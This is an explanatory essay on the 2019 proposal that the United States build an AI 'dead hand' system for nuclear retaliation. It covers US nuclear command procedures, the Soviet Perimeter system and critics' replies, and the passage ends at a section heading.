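# The 2019 Proposal for an American "Dead Hand": Automated Nuclear Retaliation by AI and the Response to It

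## How the United States decides on nuclear retaliation, and what the Soviet "Dead Hand" did

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States may need an artificial-intelligence system able to detect a nuclear attack, choose a pre-approved response and order it. Both were deterrence specialists who taught nuclear command courses for the US Air Force, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They called the idea a "dead hand", the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead or cut off from their forces. The United States built no equivalent. Its retaliation depends first on the president giving an order in time, and the dispute over the 2019 proposal is largely about whether that arrangement still works.

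### From detection to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, command posts, communication links, people and procedures that the United States uses to detect a nuclear attack and give orders to its nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how AI might enter this system, describes two longstanding demands on it. The weapons must always be usable exactly as the president orders, and never without the president's authorization. These demands conflict because a safeguard that blocks a mistaken launch can also slow an intended one.

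The first sign of an attack would probably come from infrared sensors on US satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Ground radars then detect the missile itself in flight. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the short routes over the Arctic, and radars on Cape Cod and in California cover the likely approaches of submarine-launched missiles. Specialists call this double check dual phenomenology, meaning that two independent sources using different physical principles have to show the same event. Either source can be wrong, but both are unlikely to make the same error at the same moment. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as a missile launch, an error of the kind that a radar check can expose.

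The check screens out false alarms that begin in the satellites alone or in the radars alone, but not errors that begin elsewhere, as Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation analysis of how nuclear war might start by mistake. Two such errors caused false alarms even though no sensor had failed. In 1979, someone accidentally ran a training tape on the warning computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and the screens showed a large Soviet strike. In 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning.

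Officers therefore have to judge the warning, which they do in a series of conference calls over secure lines. The first calls assess the sensor data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate the response. A final conference oversees the sending of any order. The calls connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The 1979 alarm went no further than a threat assessment conference.

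The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds that it rests mostly on policy tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president does not need advisers' agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, though the Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.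 Erin Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes sole authority as also a restriction, one of several reforms intended to keep a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a nuclear war.

A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, called the "football", that holds prepared war plans. The president picks a plan or, if time permits, asks Strategic Command for another, and then proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon and Strategic Command turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it over several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and at least two people must act before anything launches. Commanders can recall a bomber after takeoff, but they cannot disable a ballistic missile in flight.

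### How long the president has

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile launched from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast might take about half that. If the United States wants to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land, it has to detect and assess the attack, hold the conference calls, get the president's decision, transmit the order and launch within that time. The Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. It does not tie that estimate to one kind of missile, but a 15-minute flight would leave less time than a 30-minute one. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness" and unsuited to debating the decision.

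The ten minutes apply only to launch under attack, in which the president orders retaliation after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. (Barrett distinguishes this from "launch on warning", which requires less evidence from fewer sensors, while Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.) The argument for launching this early is that an attack could destroy American missiles in their silos and, worse, damage the command system needed to order a reply. The alternative is a second strike, which means absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever survives. This gives the president hours or longer to decide, provided that the president or a lawful successor is alive and can still communicate with the forces. An attacker may try to prevent this through decapitation, which means killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their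 forces so that no one can order the use of the surviving weapons.

Missile submarines give the United States reasons both to launch early and to wait. Missiles fired from an enemy submarine near the American coast would have the shortest flight time, which makes them well suited to a decapitation strike and is a reason to launch early. American submarines at sea are the strongest reason to wait. They are the hardest part of the US force to find and might survive an attack on American soil untouched, so the president can delay a response without losing the ability to make one. Bombers that have left their bases in a crisis give the president some of the same freedom.

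A surviving submarine still needs an order. It stays submerged to avoid giving away its position and listens for very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can transmit these signals through long wires trailing behind them. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communication has ceased. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

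The United States guards against decapitation by having people in other places who can take over. It has hardened command centers outside Washington, including one inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania, and airborne command posts. If the centers on the ground stop working, classified rules for passing down authority authorize a general or admiral aboard one of these aircraft to direct nuclear operations with a battle staff of about twenty. The aircraft can also send launch commands to the land-based missiles.

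The extent to which US war plans rely on launch under attack is secret. Some analysts told the Congressional Research Service or have written elsewhere that it was the leading option throughout the Cold War. Critics want to abandon it because a president who acted on one of that era's false warnings would have started a nuclear war. Defenders respond that the president can always wait and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Both sides agree that the time pressure comes from wanting to keep the option of a prompt launch.

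### What Perimeter did

Soviet planners faced the same problem, with a stronger fear of losing Moscow in the first minutes. Russia normally sends nuclear orders through a computer-aided system called Kazbek. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable Kazbek terminal, the Russian counterpart of the U.S. nuclear football. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) explains that missile units receive permission to fire only when codes arrive from at least two of the three. Perimeter is the backup in case Kazbek and the separate command systems of the rocket forces, navy and air force are all lost.

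Barrett and ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, give much the same outline of how it worked, and Ryabikhin supplies the detail about the rockets:

1. Officials switched the system on in a crisis. In quiet times it normally stayed off.
2. Sensors then monitored for the physical marks of a nuclear explosion: light, radioactivity, seismic shock and a jump in air pressure.
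3. If they registered one, the system tested its communication links to the political and military leadership.
4. If those links were dead, authority to launch passed to officers on duty in a hardened underground bunker.
5. If the officers went ahead, they fired command rockets. These were modified intercontinental missiles, designated 15A11, with powerful radio transmitters on board, and in flight they relayed a launch order to every surviving land-based and submarine missile.

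Perimeter may have been meant more to reassure Soviet generals than to deter Americans, since a secret system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. According to Barrett, who draws on earlier histories, a general who trusted that retaliation would happen anyway had less reason to press for striking first or for launching on the first uncertain warning. Perimeter would then have given the leadership time to see whether an alarm was real.

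Accounts of Dead Hand differ on minor details and, more importantly, on whether a person had to decide to launch. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defense ministry's website, dates the system to 1986, while Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says it was on duty in 1985 with three officers in the bunker. Barrett describes a single operator, perhaps a defense official who moved in when the crisis began. The Moscow Times (2020), relying on unnamed earlier reports, describes a system that would trigger missile launches automatically. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that AI software forms its core, but labels it unconfirmed. But ABC News states that the machine "wasn't totally automatic", and Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, hold that the computer only combined the signals and presented them to the person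 in charge.

The version with officers in the loop is better supported. It is more detailed, and part of it comes from an insider. ABC News relied on the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had spoken at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. Barrett also cites Thompson and Yarynich, so the agreement among Western accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them repeat the same testimony. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes that what people know of the system comes from rumor, mostly in the Western press.

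Even if the officers were there, they may have had little basis for a decision. In Barrett's account, the operator would have known almost nothing beyond the two facts that had already tripped the system, an apparent explosion and a dead communications line. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb near Moscow during a standoff with the United States. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, sees on the console that every condition for retaliation has been met, and has an hour to launch at the United States, with no way to learn who set off the bomb. A large meteorite could trip the same sensors if it exploded close enough to Moscow. A human was in the loop in the sense that the rockets would not fly until someone chose to fire them, but nearly all the evidence for that choice came from the machine.

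Even less is known about Perimeter's present state. Western analysts have disagreed about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place at a lower level of alert. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had responded to Thompson's description of the system by saying, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The firmest public statement came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. A later report by the Russian agency Interfax-AVN, which the blog Russian Defense Policy translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, said the system "has been modernized". In November 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command and control, according to The Moscow Times, but he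 was speaking about the whole apparatus, not Perimeter in particular. None of this establishes what Perimeter can do today or how much of it runs without people.

The United States once had a similar set of command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which would broadcast orders to the nuclear forces when other links had failed. Reiner and Wehsener quote an account according to which Washington never combined it with anything like the dead hand, "out of fear of accidents". The American system had no network of blast sensors, and it did not transfer launch authority to a bunker when communication lines went dead. Authority was still passed down through rules and officers in aircraft. As far as anyone has described them, neither country's rockets came with a machine that chose among different kinds of retaliation, and Perimeter's only order to relay was to launch everything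 that was left.

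## The argument Lowther and McGiffin made in August 2019

Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the article that started the dispute, appeared on August 16, 2019, in War on the Rocks, which publishes commentary by and for national security specialists. Both men had worked for years in the field they were writing about.

Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, a nonprofit that connects Louisiana Tech University with the Defense Department. He taught deterrence strategy, the history of NC3 and the assessment of attack warnings in courses for the Air Force. A conference biography, *Dr. Adam Lowther*, lists him as founding director of the Air Force's School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies from 2015 to 2018 and as a professor at an Army school starting in August 2019, so he may have been leaving Louisiana Tech when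 the article came out.

McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel with 17 years in nuclear work, was associate dean of the Air Force Institute of Technology's School of Strategic Force Studies. According to his official biography, the Air Force Institute of Technology's *Curtis D. McGiffin*, he had flown as a navigator on airborne command posts and later headed the Joint Staff division responsible for nuclear command, control and communications. He had also run the Louisiana Tech institute before becoming associate dean. Both men later joined the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, a think tank McGiffin co-founded, according to JAPCC's *Adam Lowther* and Missouri State University's *Curtis D. McGiffin*.

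Lowther's and McGiffin's employers worked closely together in 2019. The Louisiana institute wrote three NC3 courses for Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. Green, in *New NC3 courses strengthen the U.S. nuclear enterprise*, counts 23 workshops between fall 2018 and summer 2020. Patterson reports in *NC3 courses are available to Air Force Global Strike Command Airmen* that the Air Force Institute of Technology was paying for the courses by the time of the pandemic. Even the entry-level courses dealt with secret material. Lowther and McGiffin may therefore have known more about American warning times than they could print, but their article relies on public sources, and readers can judge it only on those.

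The article was not a statement of Air Force policy. Lowther and McGiffin declared that the views were theirs alone and did not represent the Defense Department, Louisiana Tech or Missouri State University, where McGiffin also taught. Readers could understandably be confused, because Air University, which educates Air Force officers, reposted the article in the news section of its official website. The wording matches the War on the Rocks version, including the notes about the authors and the disclaimer, and the university added no reporting or endorsement. The site carries other outside work too. For example, the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished a summary of RAND's *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* there under the byline "By RAND".

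### The case that time is running out

The authors do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Deterrence depends on an adversary believing that the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out.
2. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are shrinking the time available for doing so.
3. Modernizing the existing system does not win the time back.
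4. The United States therefore has to change its approach to nuclear deterrence.

They call the second step "attack-time compression". RAND, a policy research organization, had already warned two years earlier that hypersonic missiles would "further compress the timelines" for a country under attack. Lowther and McGiffin trace the trend back to the 1950s, when Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less. The United States responded by building satellites, undersea sensors and long-range radars, and its officials remained confident that a president could act in time. Lowther and McGiffin think this confidence is no longer justified.

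Their first premise, which they treat as common ground, is the deterrence theory that an adversary will hold back as long as it believes it cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation or stop the country from commanding its forces. They say this requires an assured ability to direct "a second strike", which can wait until the enemy's missiles have landed. If that ability is what deters, a missile's flight time matters less than whether the communication links and the president, or a successor, survive the attack. The article does not separate this problem of survival from the time pressure of launch under attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger a faster decision would remove.

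Lowther and McGiffin give most of their evidence for the second premise. The best-known piece is an estimate from Richard Moore, an engineer at RAND, who said of hypersonic cruise missiles that "you may have six minutes" between launch and impact. Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017) had already reported Moore's estimate of "as little as six minutes" for a missile launched from an aircraft. Six minutes is therefore the short end of a range, and it assumes that the aircraft is fairly close to the target. At 5,000 kilometers per hour, the speed above which RAND calls a missile hypersonic, a missile travels 500 kilometers in six minutes.

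The RAND study that Defense One was reporting on examined the spread of these missiles to other countries and did not set out to estimate American warning time. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017) summarizes the study's main recommendation, that the three leading powers agree not to export them. Lowther and McGiffin later write that a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision". The president would have even less time in the case Moore had in mind, because detecting the attack and sending the order would use up part of the six minutes. A slower or more distant missile would leave more time. Lowther and McGiffin also acknowledge that America's adversaries were still developing hypersonic cruise missiles in 2019.

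Hypersonic glide vehicles pose a different problem. A rocket releases the vehicle, which then glides through the atmosphere at speeds that Lowther and McGiffin put near Mach 20, or twenty times the speed of sound. It can steer around defenses and conceal its target until the last few seconds. To show the danger, they quote Richard Speier, also of RAND, and the Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review. Both passages are mainly about how hard these weapons are to shoot down. That difficulty is a real weakness for the United States, but it does not in itself leave less time to decide, since the president could receive a timely warning even if American missile defenses failed completely.

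Stealthy cruise missiles, which Russia already had, also reduce the time available to respond, because radar may detect them late or not at all. Most land-attack cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound, according to the Air Force's intelligence center, which Lowther and McGiffin quote. But they fly low, use hills and valleys for cover, take roundabout routes and can converge on a target from several directions at once. Ships, submarines, aircraft and trucks can all launch them, and a Russian firm was marketing a launcher that looks like a standard shipping container. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Russia could use such missiles as "precursor" weapons to knock out key parts of the command system before the main attack. The United States might then lose the means of ordering a response before anyone had decided on one.

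They add that Russia is hard to predict, and point out that neither the intelligence agencies nor Washington's experts foresaw the invasion of Crimea. They also list "weaponized artificial intelligence" among the technologies making the American system too slow, but never explain how an enemy's AI would do this.

The third premise, that modernization will not help, has the least support. Lowther and McGiffin name two programs, a new land-based missile called the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent and a new nuclear cruise missile for bombers. They favor both but say that neither solves the problem. That is plausible, because a new missile in an old silo gives the president no extra warning. But these are weapons, and the premise concerns the command system. Lowther and McGiffin say that planners expect some communication to continue through an attack, over a reduced set of links known as the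 "thin line", and that this expectation "may no longer be accurate". They do not examine the planned sensors, satellites and communication links or show that these would still leave the president too little time.

### Three ways out without AI

If the first three premises are right, the United States has to do something different, but not necessarily build an AI system. Lowther and McGiffin put forward three other options first.

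The United States could build forces that would survive an unexpected first strike, so that the president could decide how to respond after the attack rather than during it. For example, Lowther and McGiffin suggest putting the new land-based missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos, as Russia has done with part of its force. They accept that this might deter an attack just as well, since an enemy would gain little from surprise. But they warn that the country would have to accept many deaths in the first strike, might lose its leaders, and would probably lose part of its arsenal and command system. It would also have to rework a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

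Lowther and McGiffin count the deaths against this option alone, which is strange because a prompt American launch does not stop missiles already on their way. An automated system would not save those people either, unless the threat of it prevented the attack. Lowther and McGiffin also write about mobile missiles at some length but leave out the American missile submarines already at sea. Anyone who argues that the United States needs a much stronger second strike should explain why those submarines are not enough.

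The second possibility is pre-emption. The United States would spend more on strategic warning, meaning surveillance and intelligence that could reveal an enemy's preparations, and would adopt a policy of striking first when an attack looked imminent. Lowther and McGiffin write that "kill or be killed" would become the motto of the nuclear forces. They think such a policy might make adversaries more careful about approaching American red lines. They call it "antithetical to American values" and expect it to be controversial, but argue that it may be preferable to the destruction of American society.

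Lowther and McGiffin do not discuss what would happen if the intelligence were wrong, in which case the United States would have started a nuclear war. Their own example of Crimea counts against them, because if American intelligence could not foresee that invasion, it is hard to see why a president should rely on its next judgment of Russian intentions to order a nuclear first strike.

The third option is to put the adversary under the same time pressure. The United States could station ground-launched cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near the adversary's borders or coasts, and put its new nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. The aim would be to make both sides so vulnerable that they would negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of such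 missiles, as a precedent. They concede that fear of a surprise attack can itself be destabilizing, and that the plan fails if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part. In that case they expect a race for the ability to strike first.

### The system they had in mind

The remaining option is an NC3 system built on artificial intelligence, which the authors say "could overcome" attack-time compression. Their clearest description of it comes earlier in the article, in a passage about how the present arrangement might change. It would work as follows:

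1. In peacetime, the president decides which response should follow which kind of attack.
2. When an attack comes, the AI system detects it.
3. The system assesses the attack and selects the response that fits, from among those the president has approved.
4. The system directs the forces to carry it out.

Under the proposal, the president would pre-select retaliation options for particular scenarios. This would save time because nobody would have to reach the president, explain the situation and wait for an answer. The president currently judges an actual warning, with some idea of the political crisis around it, but would instead judge hypothetical attacks in advance, and software would determine whether a real event matched one of them.

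Lowther and McGiffin do not say whether the president could stop the system once it had detected an attack, whether it would run all the time or only in a crisis, or how certain a detection would have to be before the system acted. They also give no example of an attack and the appropriate response. In the steps they describe, no human decision comes between detecting the attack and ordering retaliation.

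This is why Lowther and McGiffin say their system would go well beyond Perimeter, which they compare to an automated "dead man" switch. In their proposal, "the system itself would determine the response", based on its own assessment of the incoming attack. The two systems also differ in when they would act, though Lowther and McGiffin do not dwell on this. Perimeter was for use after the first explosions, once the leadership had gone silent, whereas the American system would act during an attack, when the president might be alive and reachable. The name "dead hand" is misleading in that respect, since the machine would take over because the president was too slow, even if the president was still alive.

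Lowther and McGiffin knew how their proposal would sound, and they mention the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the war computer in *WarGames* and Skynet from the *Terminator* films. They also acknowledge that earlier American leaders deliberately limited automation. From the 1960s on, the United States automated parts of threat detection, message traffic and weapon guidance, but it kept a human in the loop for the most important assessments and for launch decisions because a failure there would have been catastrophic. Lowther and McGiffin argue that the danger of being too slow has grown, though they do not claim that the danger of failure has gone away.

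### KAIROS and the limits of learning

Lowther and McGiffin point to a research program called Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas, or KAIROS, as an example of how such a system might work. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, had announced its program only seven months before the article, in January 2019. The announcement, *Generating Actionable Understanding of Real-World Phenomena with AI* (2019), included an invitation for potential researchers to attend a first information day.

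A schema, in psychology, is general knowledge about how a familiar kind of event goes. DARPA's example is buying groceries, which involves certain actions (payment), roles (a buyer and a seller) and an order (the cashier scans the items before the customer pays). Someone who knows the schema can recognize a purchase from a few fragments and guess what comes next. KAIROS was to do something similar with world events. In the first stage, researchers would develop software that learned schemas from large amounts of data by finding small events that tend to occur together. In the second, the software would use these schemas to link scattered reports, drawn from text, images and other material in several languages, into one larger event and predict how it would unfold.

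A nuclear attack would also reach the command system as separate signals, perhaps unusual submarine movements, then heat detected by a satellite, then a radar track. Software that could recognize the pattern might combine these signals faster than officers on a conference call. Lowther and McGiffin write that fusing the events of an attack in this way "may ensure rapid comprehension" and lead to prompt responses.

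KAIROS covers only part of what Lowther and McGiffin need. DARPA planned a "semi-automated" system that would bring events to the attention of its users, and its announcement does not mention nuclear weapons. The program was meant to help people understand events. It did not include choosing a military response or sending an order, the steps that make the 2019 proposal controversial. According to the program's page, *KAIROS*, DARPA wanted a new approach because older systems with handwritten rules could not cope with the variety of real data, and systems that learned from examples needed far too many that people had labeled by hand. A system built to recognize nuclear attacks on the United States would have no real examples to learn from.

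Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge this difficulty and call the ability to learn and adapt "the biggest challenge". They note that AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go through repeated play, which nuclear conflict does not allow. They conclude that a "general" AI that learns may be far harder to design than a "narrow" one that carries out limited analysis and decision-making.

The comparison is a little confused, because AlphaGo Zero was a narrow system that could learn, but only to play Go. Whether a system learns is a separate question from how many kinds of task it can handle. The lack of real examples is just as much a problem for a narrow system that has to learn what an attack looks like. Programmers could write the criteria themselves, and Lowther and McGiffin seem to have this in mind when they mention planned options that meet "the criteria designed by programmers". But then the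 system would depend on how well those programmers had imagined an attack that nobody has seen.

In the same passage, the proposal becomes more modest. Lowther and McGiffin write that AI is perhaps best suited to "assist humans" in detecting an attack and working out which planned option fits. They say it might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree", but with six minutes or less the basic problem would remain. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, just before it, that an AI-based system could overcome the problem. It also differs from their earlier description, in which the president decides beforehand and leaves the rest to the machine. An assistant that recommends an option still has to wait for the president to decide, so it cannot save that time.

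The expert testimony that Lowther and McGiffin cite supports the smaller role for AI. They quote Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, on the uses of machine learning across "all aspects of the nuclear enterprise". His list includes better early warning, help for human analysts, protection against cyberattacks, management of personnel and resources, and stronger non-nuclear defenses, but not choosing or ordering a nuclear response. Lowther and McGiffin argue only briefly for giving AI more to do, writing that it can process large amounts of information very quickly and weigh alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner".

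### How firm the proposal was

The strongest claim in the article is in its title, which says that America "needs" a dead hand. In the text, the United States "may need to develop" an automated system, it "may be necessary" to do so, and the country "could" build one. Lowther and McGiffin warn that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and that "its failures are numerous". They add that nobody should dismiss respected experts' fear that designers will be unable to control what they create. In the conclusion they write that it is "not our primary concern" whether the United States builds the AI system, chooses one of the other options or finds another path, but they insist that neither the current modernization plan nor the ideas of "nuclear minimalists" take proper account of the shrinking time to decide.

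Taken literally, the article is a demand that the United States deal with attack-time compression, with an AI system as one candidate. But Lowther and McGiffin give that candidate more weight by introducing it in the opening paragraphs, before any of the alternatives, and returning to it after explaining the drawbacks of the other three options. It is also the only option they say could overcome the problem. In their 2024 follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they write that in 2019 they had "proposed the development" of an AI-enabled system to "partially address" their concern. They evidently regarded it as a proposal, though "partially" is closer to the cautious passages of the 2019 article than to the title they were reusing.

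The uncertainty about what the system would do probably matters more than the hedging about whether to build it. Readers who object to a machine ordering nuclear retaliation can cite the passage in which the system detects, selects and directs by itself, while those who think Lowther and McGiffin wanted faster advice for the president can cite the passage about assisting humans a few paragraphs later.

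## How analysts replied: outright rejection, and a limited role for AI

The first critics to answer Lowther and McGiffin, in August and September 2019, attacked the version of their system that orders nuclear retaliation by itself. Others then asked what role AI should have in nuclear command if it never makes the launch decision. The two groups agreed more than their tone suggests. Neither wanted a computer to order a launch, and Luke O'Brien, who wrote the fullest rejection, was willing to let computers help intelligence analysts.

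### The first press reports

Two weeks after the article appeared, Field (2019) reported on it in *Strangelove redux* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. His headline was that US experts "propose having AI control nuclear weapons", and he summed up their solution as giving AI "control over the launch button". A few days later Motherboard, Vice's technology site, described a plan to "turn over control of America's nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence" and called it a terrible idea.

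These descriptions are fair to the boldest part of the article. Both pieces quote the sentence in which Lowther and McGiffin imagine a system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces", and a system that can do this without asking anyone does control the launch. "Propose" is also fair, but "control" suggests that the AI could use the arsenal as it liked, when the president's pre-approved responses would have limited it. Both summaries also leave out the article's hedging, though Field listed the three other options and gave it as his own judgment that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" AI. Motherboard mentioned pre-emption but otherwise stated flatly that "the solution" was to give AI control. Neither piece mentions the passage in which AI would only assist people.

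Both rely on the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false. Field thought it was at least uncertain whether an AI would have made the same decision. He also interviewed Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who worried that people defer to machines and that there are no real attacks on which to train an AI. Horowitz added that a country able to retaliate later has less need to act quickly.

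Motherboard cited older accidents, including crashes that resulted from keeping American nuclear bombers in the air around the clock. One of them contaminated part of Greenland in 1968. The crashes show the danger of keeping a force ready for instant use, but they are poor evidence about AI because people were flying the aircraft. Motherboard also cited a 2018 RAND study in which experts disagreed about whether AI would make nuclear war less likely. The passage it quoted concerns AI that helps a country find its enemy's missile launchers, which might push the enemy into striking first, a different danger from automated retaliation.

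Peter W. Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Motherboard that some of the ideas "cross into bad science fictionland". He considered the pre-emption policy worse than the AI system. He was appalled that anyone would want to lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons when the president, Donald Trump, had just "anger-tweeted" a television character and "pondered nuking hurricanes".

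Singer's ranking makes sense if both options work as intended, because the automated system would retaliate only against a real attack, while the pre-emption policy would have the United States use nuclear weapons first. But a false alarm would turn automated retaliation into a first strike too, which narrows the difference between them. Singer did like some of the article's ideas, such as more spending on reconnaissance. Lowther and McGiffin had suggested this as part of the pre-emption option, but Singer wanted the better warning without the policy of striking first. His objection is also a little awkward for critics of AI, because if the danger is an impulsive president, keeping a human in the loop does not by itself make the decision a good one.

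### O'Brien's case for a human decision

The fullest rejection appeared in War on the Rocks itself on September 11, 2019. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster". O'Brien, a historian and analyst of weapons of mass destruction, was a contributing editor of the magazine. He begins, however, with an argument for using AI.

American intelligence agencies have long collected more than they can read. O'Brien's example is the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 the United States had photographs of it loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula, a known storage site for nuclear warheads where civilian cargo ships rarely docked. Later photographs showed it unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. The CIA had all of this material, but its analysts did not connect it until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. American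 commanders had therefore planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence of warheads there. Software that connected such records quickly could have warned them. It could also reassure leaders, since much of the value of intelligence in a crisis is in showing that no attack is coming.

The Aleksandrovsk case supports using AI over days or weeks, well before any launch. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about the last few minutes, when O'Brien opposes any delegation to a machine. He denies that Russia's new missiles have changed the strategic balance enough to justify it. He also doubts that a computer could follow a war the way it follows a game of Go, where every piece is always visible. Preventing escalation requires knowing what the enemy is doing, what condition one's own forces are in and how much damage the country has suffered. Before a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive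 to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and the networks that carry their data.

A system that treats missing or contradictory data as a sign of attack may launch by mistake. If designers build one that ignores such problems, O'Brien asks how it would do any better than the people it replaces. A machine might still be faster when the evidence is good, but Lowther and McGiffin feared an attack that begins by knocking out parts of the command system, which would make the evidence unreliable.

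O'Brien's last objection would hold even if the machine never made an error. He cites an IBM training document from the 1970s, which laid down that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. O'Brien applies this to nuclear war. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Whoever decides on the deaths of millions of people must be accountable for the decision.
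2. A computer cannot be accountable.
3. A computer must therefore never make that decision.

He adds that people fight wars for human aims, and that it would be wrong to hand this responsibility to a machine "no matter what comes". On this view, automating retaliation would be wrong even if the president had no time left to decide.

Lowther and McGiffin could reply that their system leaves someone accountable, because the president would have chosen the responses beforehand. But the president would not have judged whether a particular satellite signal meant that an attack was under way. If the system launched on a false alarm, the president could blame the programmers, and the programmers could blame whoever had approved their criteria. Johnson raises a similar question about war crimes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, a 2020 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies.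 If a machine commits one, the person responsible might be the programmer, the operator, the civilian who gave the order or the commander who put the machine into service.

Johnson also thinks it is a mistake to presume that people give up their responsibility when they hand over authority. If he is right, the people who built and switched on the system remain accountable for what it does, and O'Brien's second step leads less directly to his third. O'Brien could answer that blame spread over so many people is of little use.

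It is also unclear what accountability would mean after a nuclear war, when there may be no court or electorate left to enforce it. Perhaps it is useful before the decision, because a person who will be held responsible has a reason to doubt the warning, though O'Brien does not say this. He argues on moral grounds that people should make some decisions themselves, whatever the results. That will not persuade someone who mainly wants to know whether a machine would make fewer fatal mistakes than a president with six minutes to decide.

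### What O'Brien would do instead

O'Brien offers four ways of making sure that American leaders can still command their forces:

- **Mobile command posts**, which an enemy would have to find before it could destroy them.
- **Redundant infrastructure**, so that losing some command centers or links does not cut off the forces.
- **A letter of last resort** aboard each missile submarine, as in Britain.
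- **In-flight refueling for the next Air Force One**, which would let the president stay in the air for hours longer and decide from a fairly safe place.

He calls these steps affordable and well understood, but gives no costs. He also says they avoid the risk of escalation caused by "a misplaced line of code".

All four help a president who is prepared to absorb an attack and answer it afterward, but they do much less for one who wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Refueling does not help a president who cannot reach the aircraft in time, and a longer flight does not protect the missiles in their silos. O'Brien in effect adopts Lowther and McGiffin's option of a stronger second strike, but he would protect the people who give the orders instead of making the missiles mobile. This directly addresses the fear of decapitation, but it relieves the time pressure only if the United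 States is willing to wait before retaliating.

The letter of last resort has more in common with the 2019 proposal than O'Brien acknowledges. A prime minister who writes one also chooses a response in peacetime, without knowing what the attack will look like. But a submarine captain has to judge whether the moment to open the letter has come, and can take time over it because no incoming missile forces a quick decision. An American version would still require a president to rely on an order written in advance instead of one given during the war.

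O'Brien concludes that AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself". On that point he agrees with the more cautious passages of the 2019 article.

### Counting the places where AI might go

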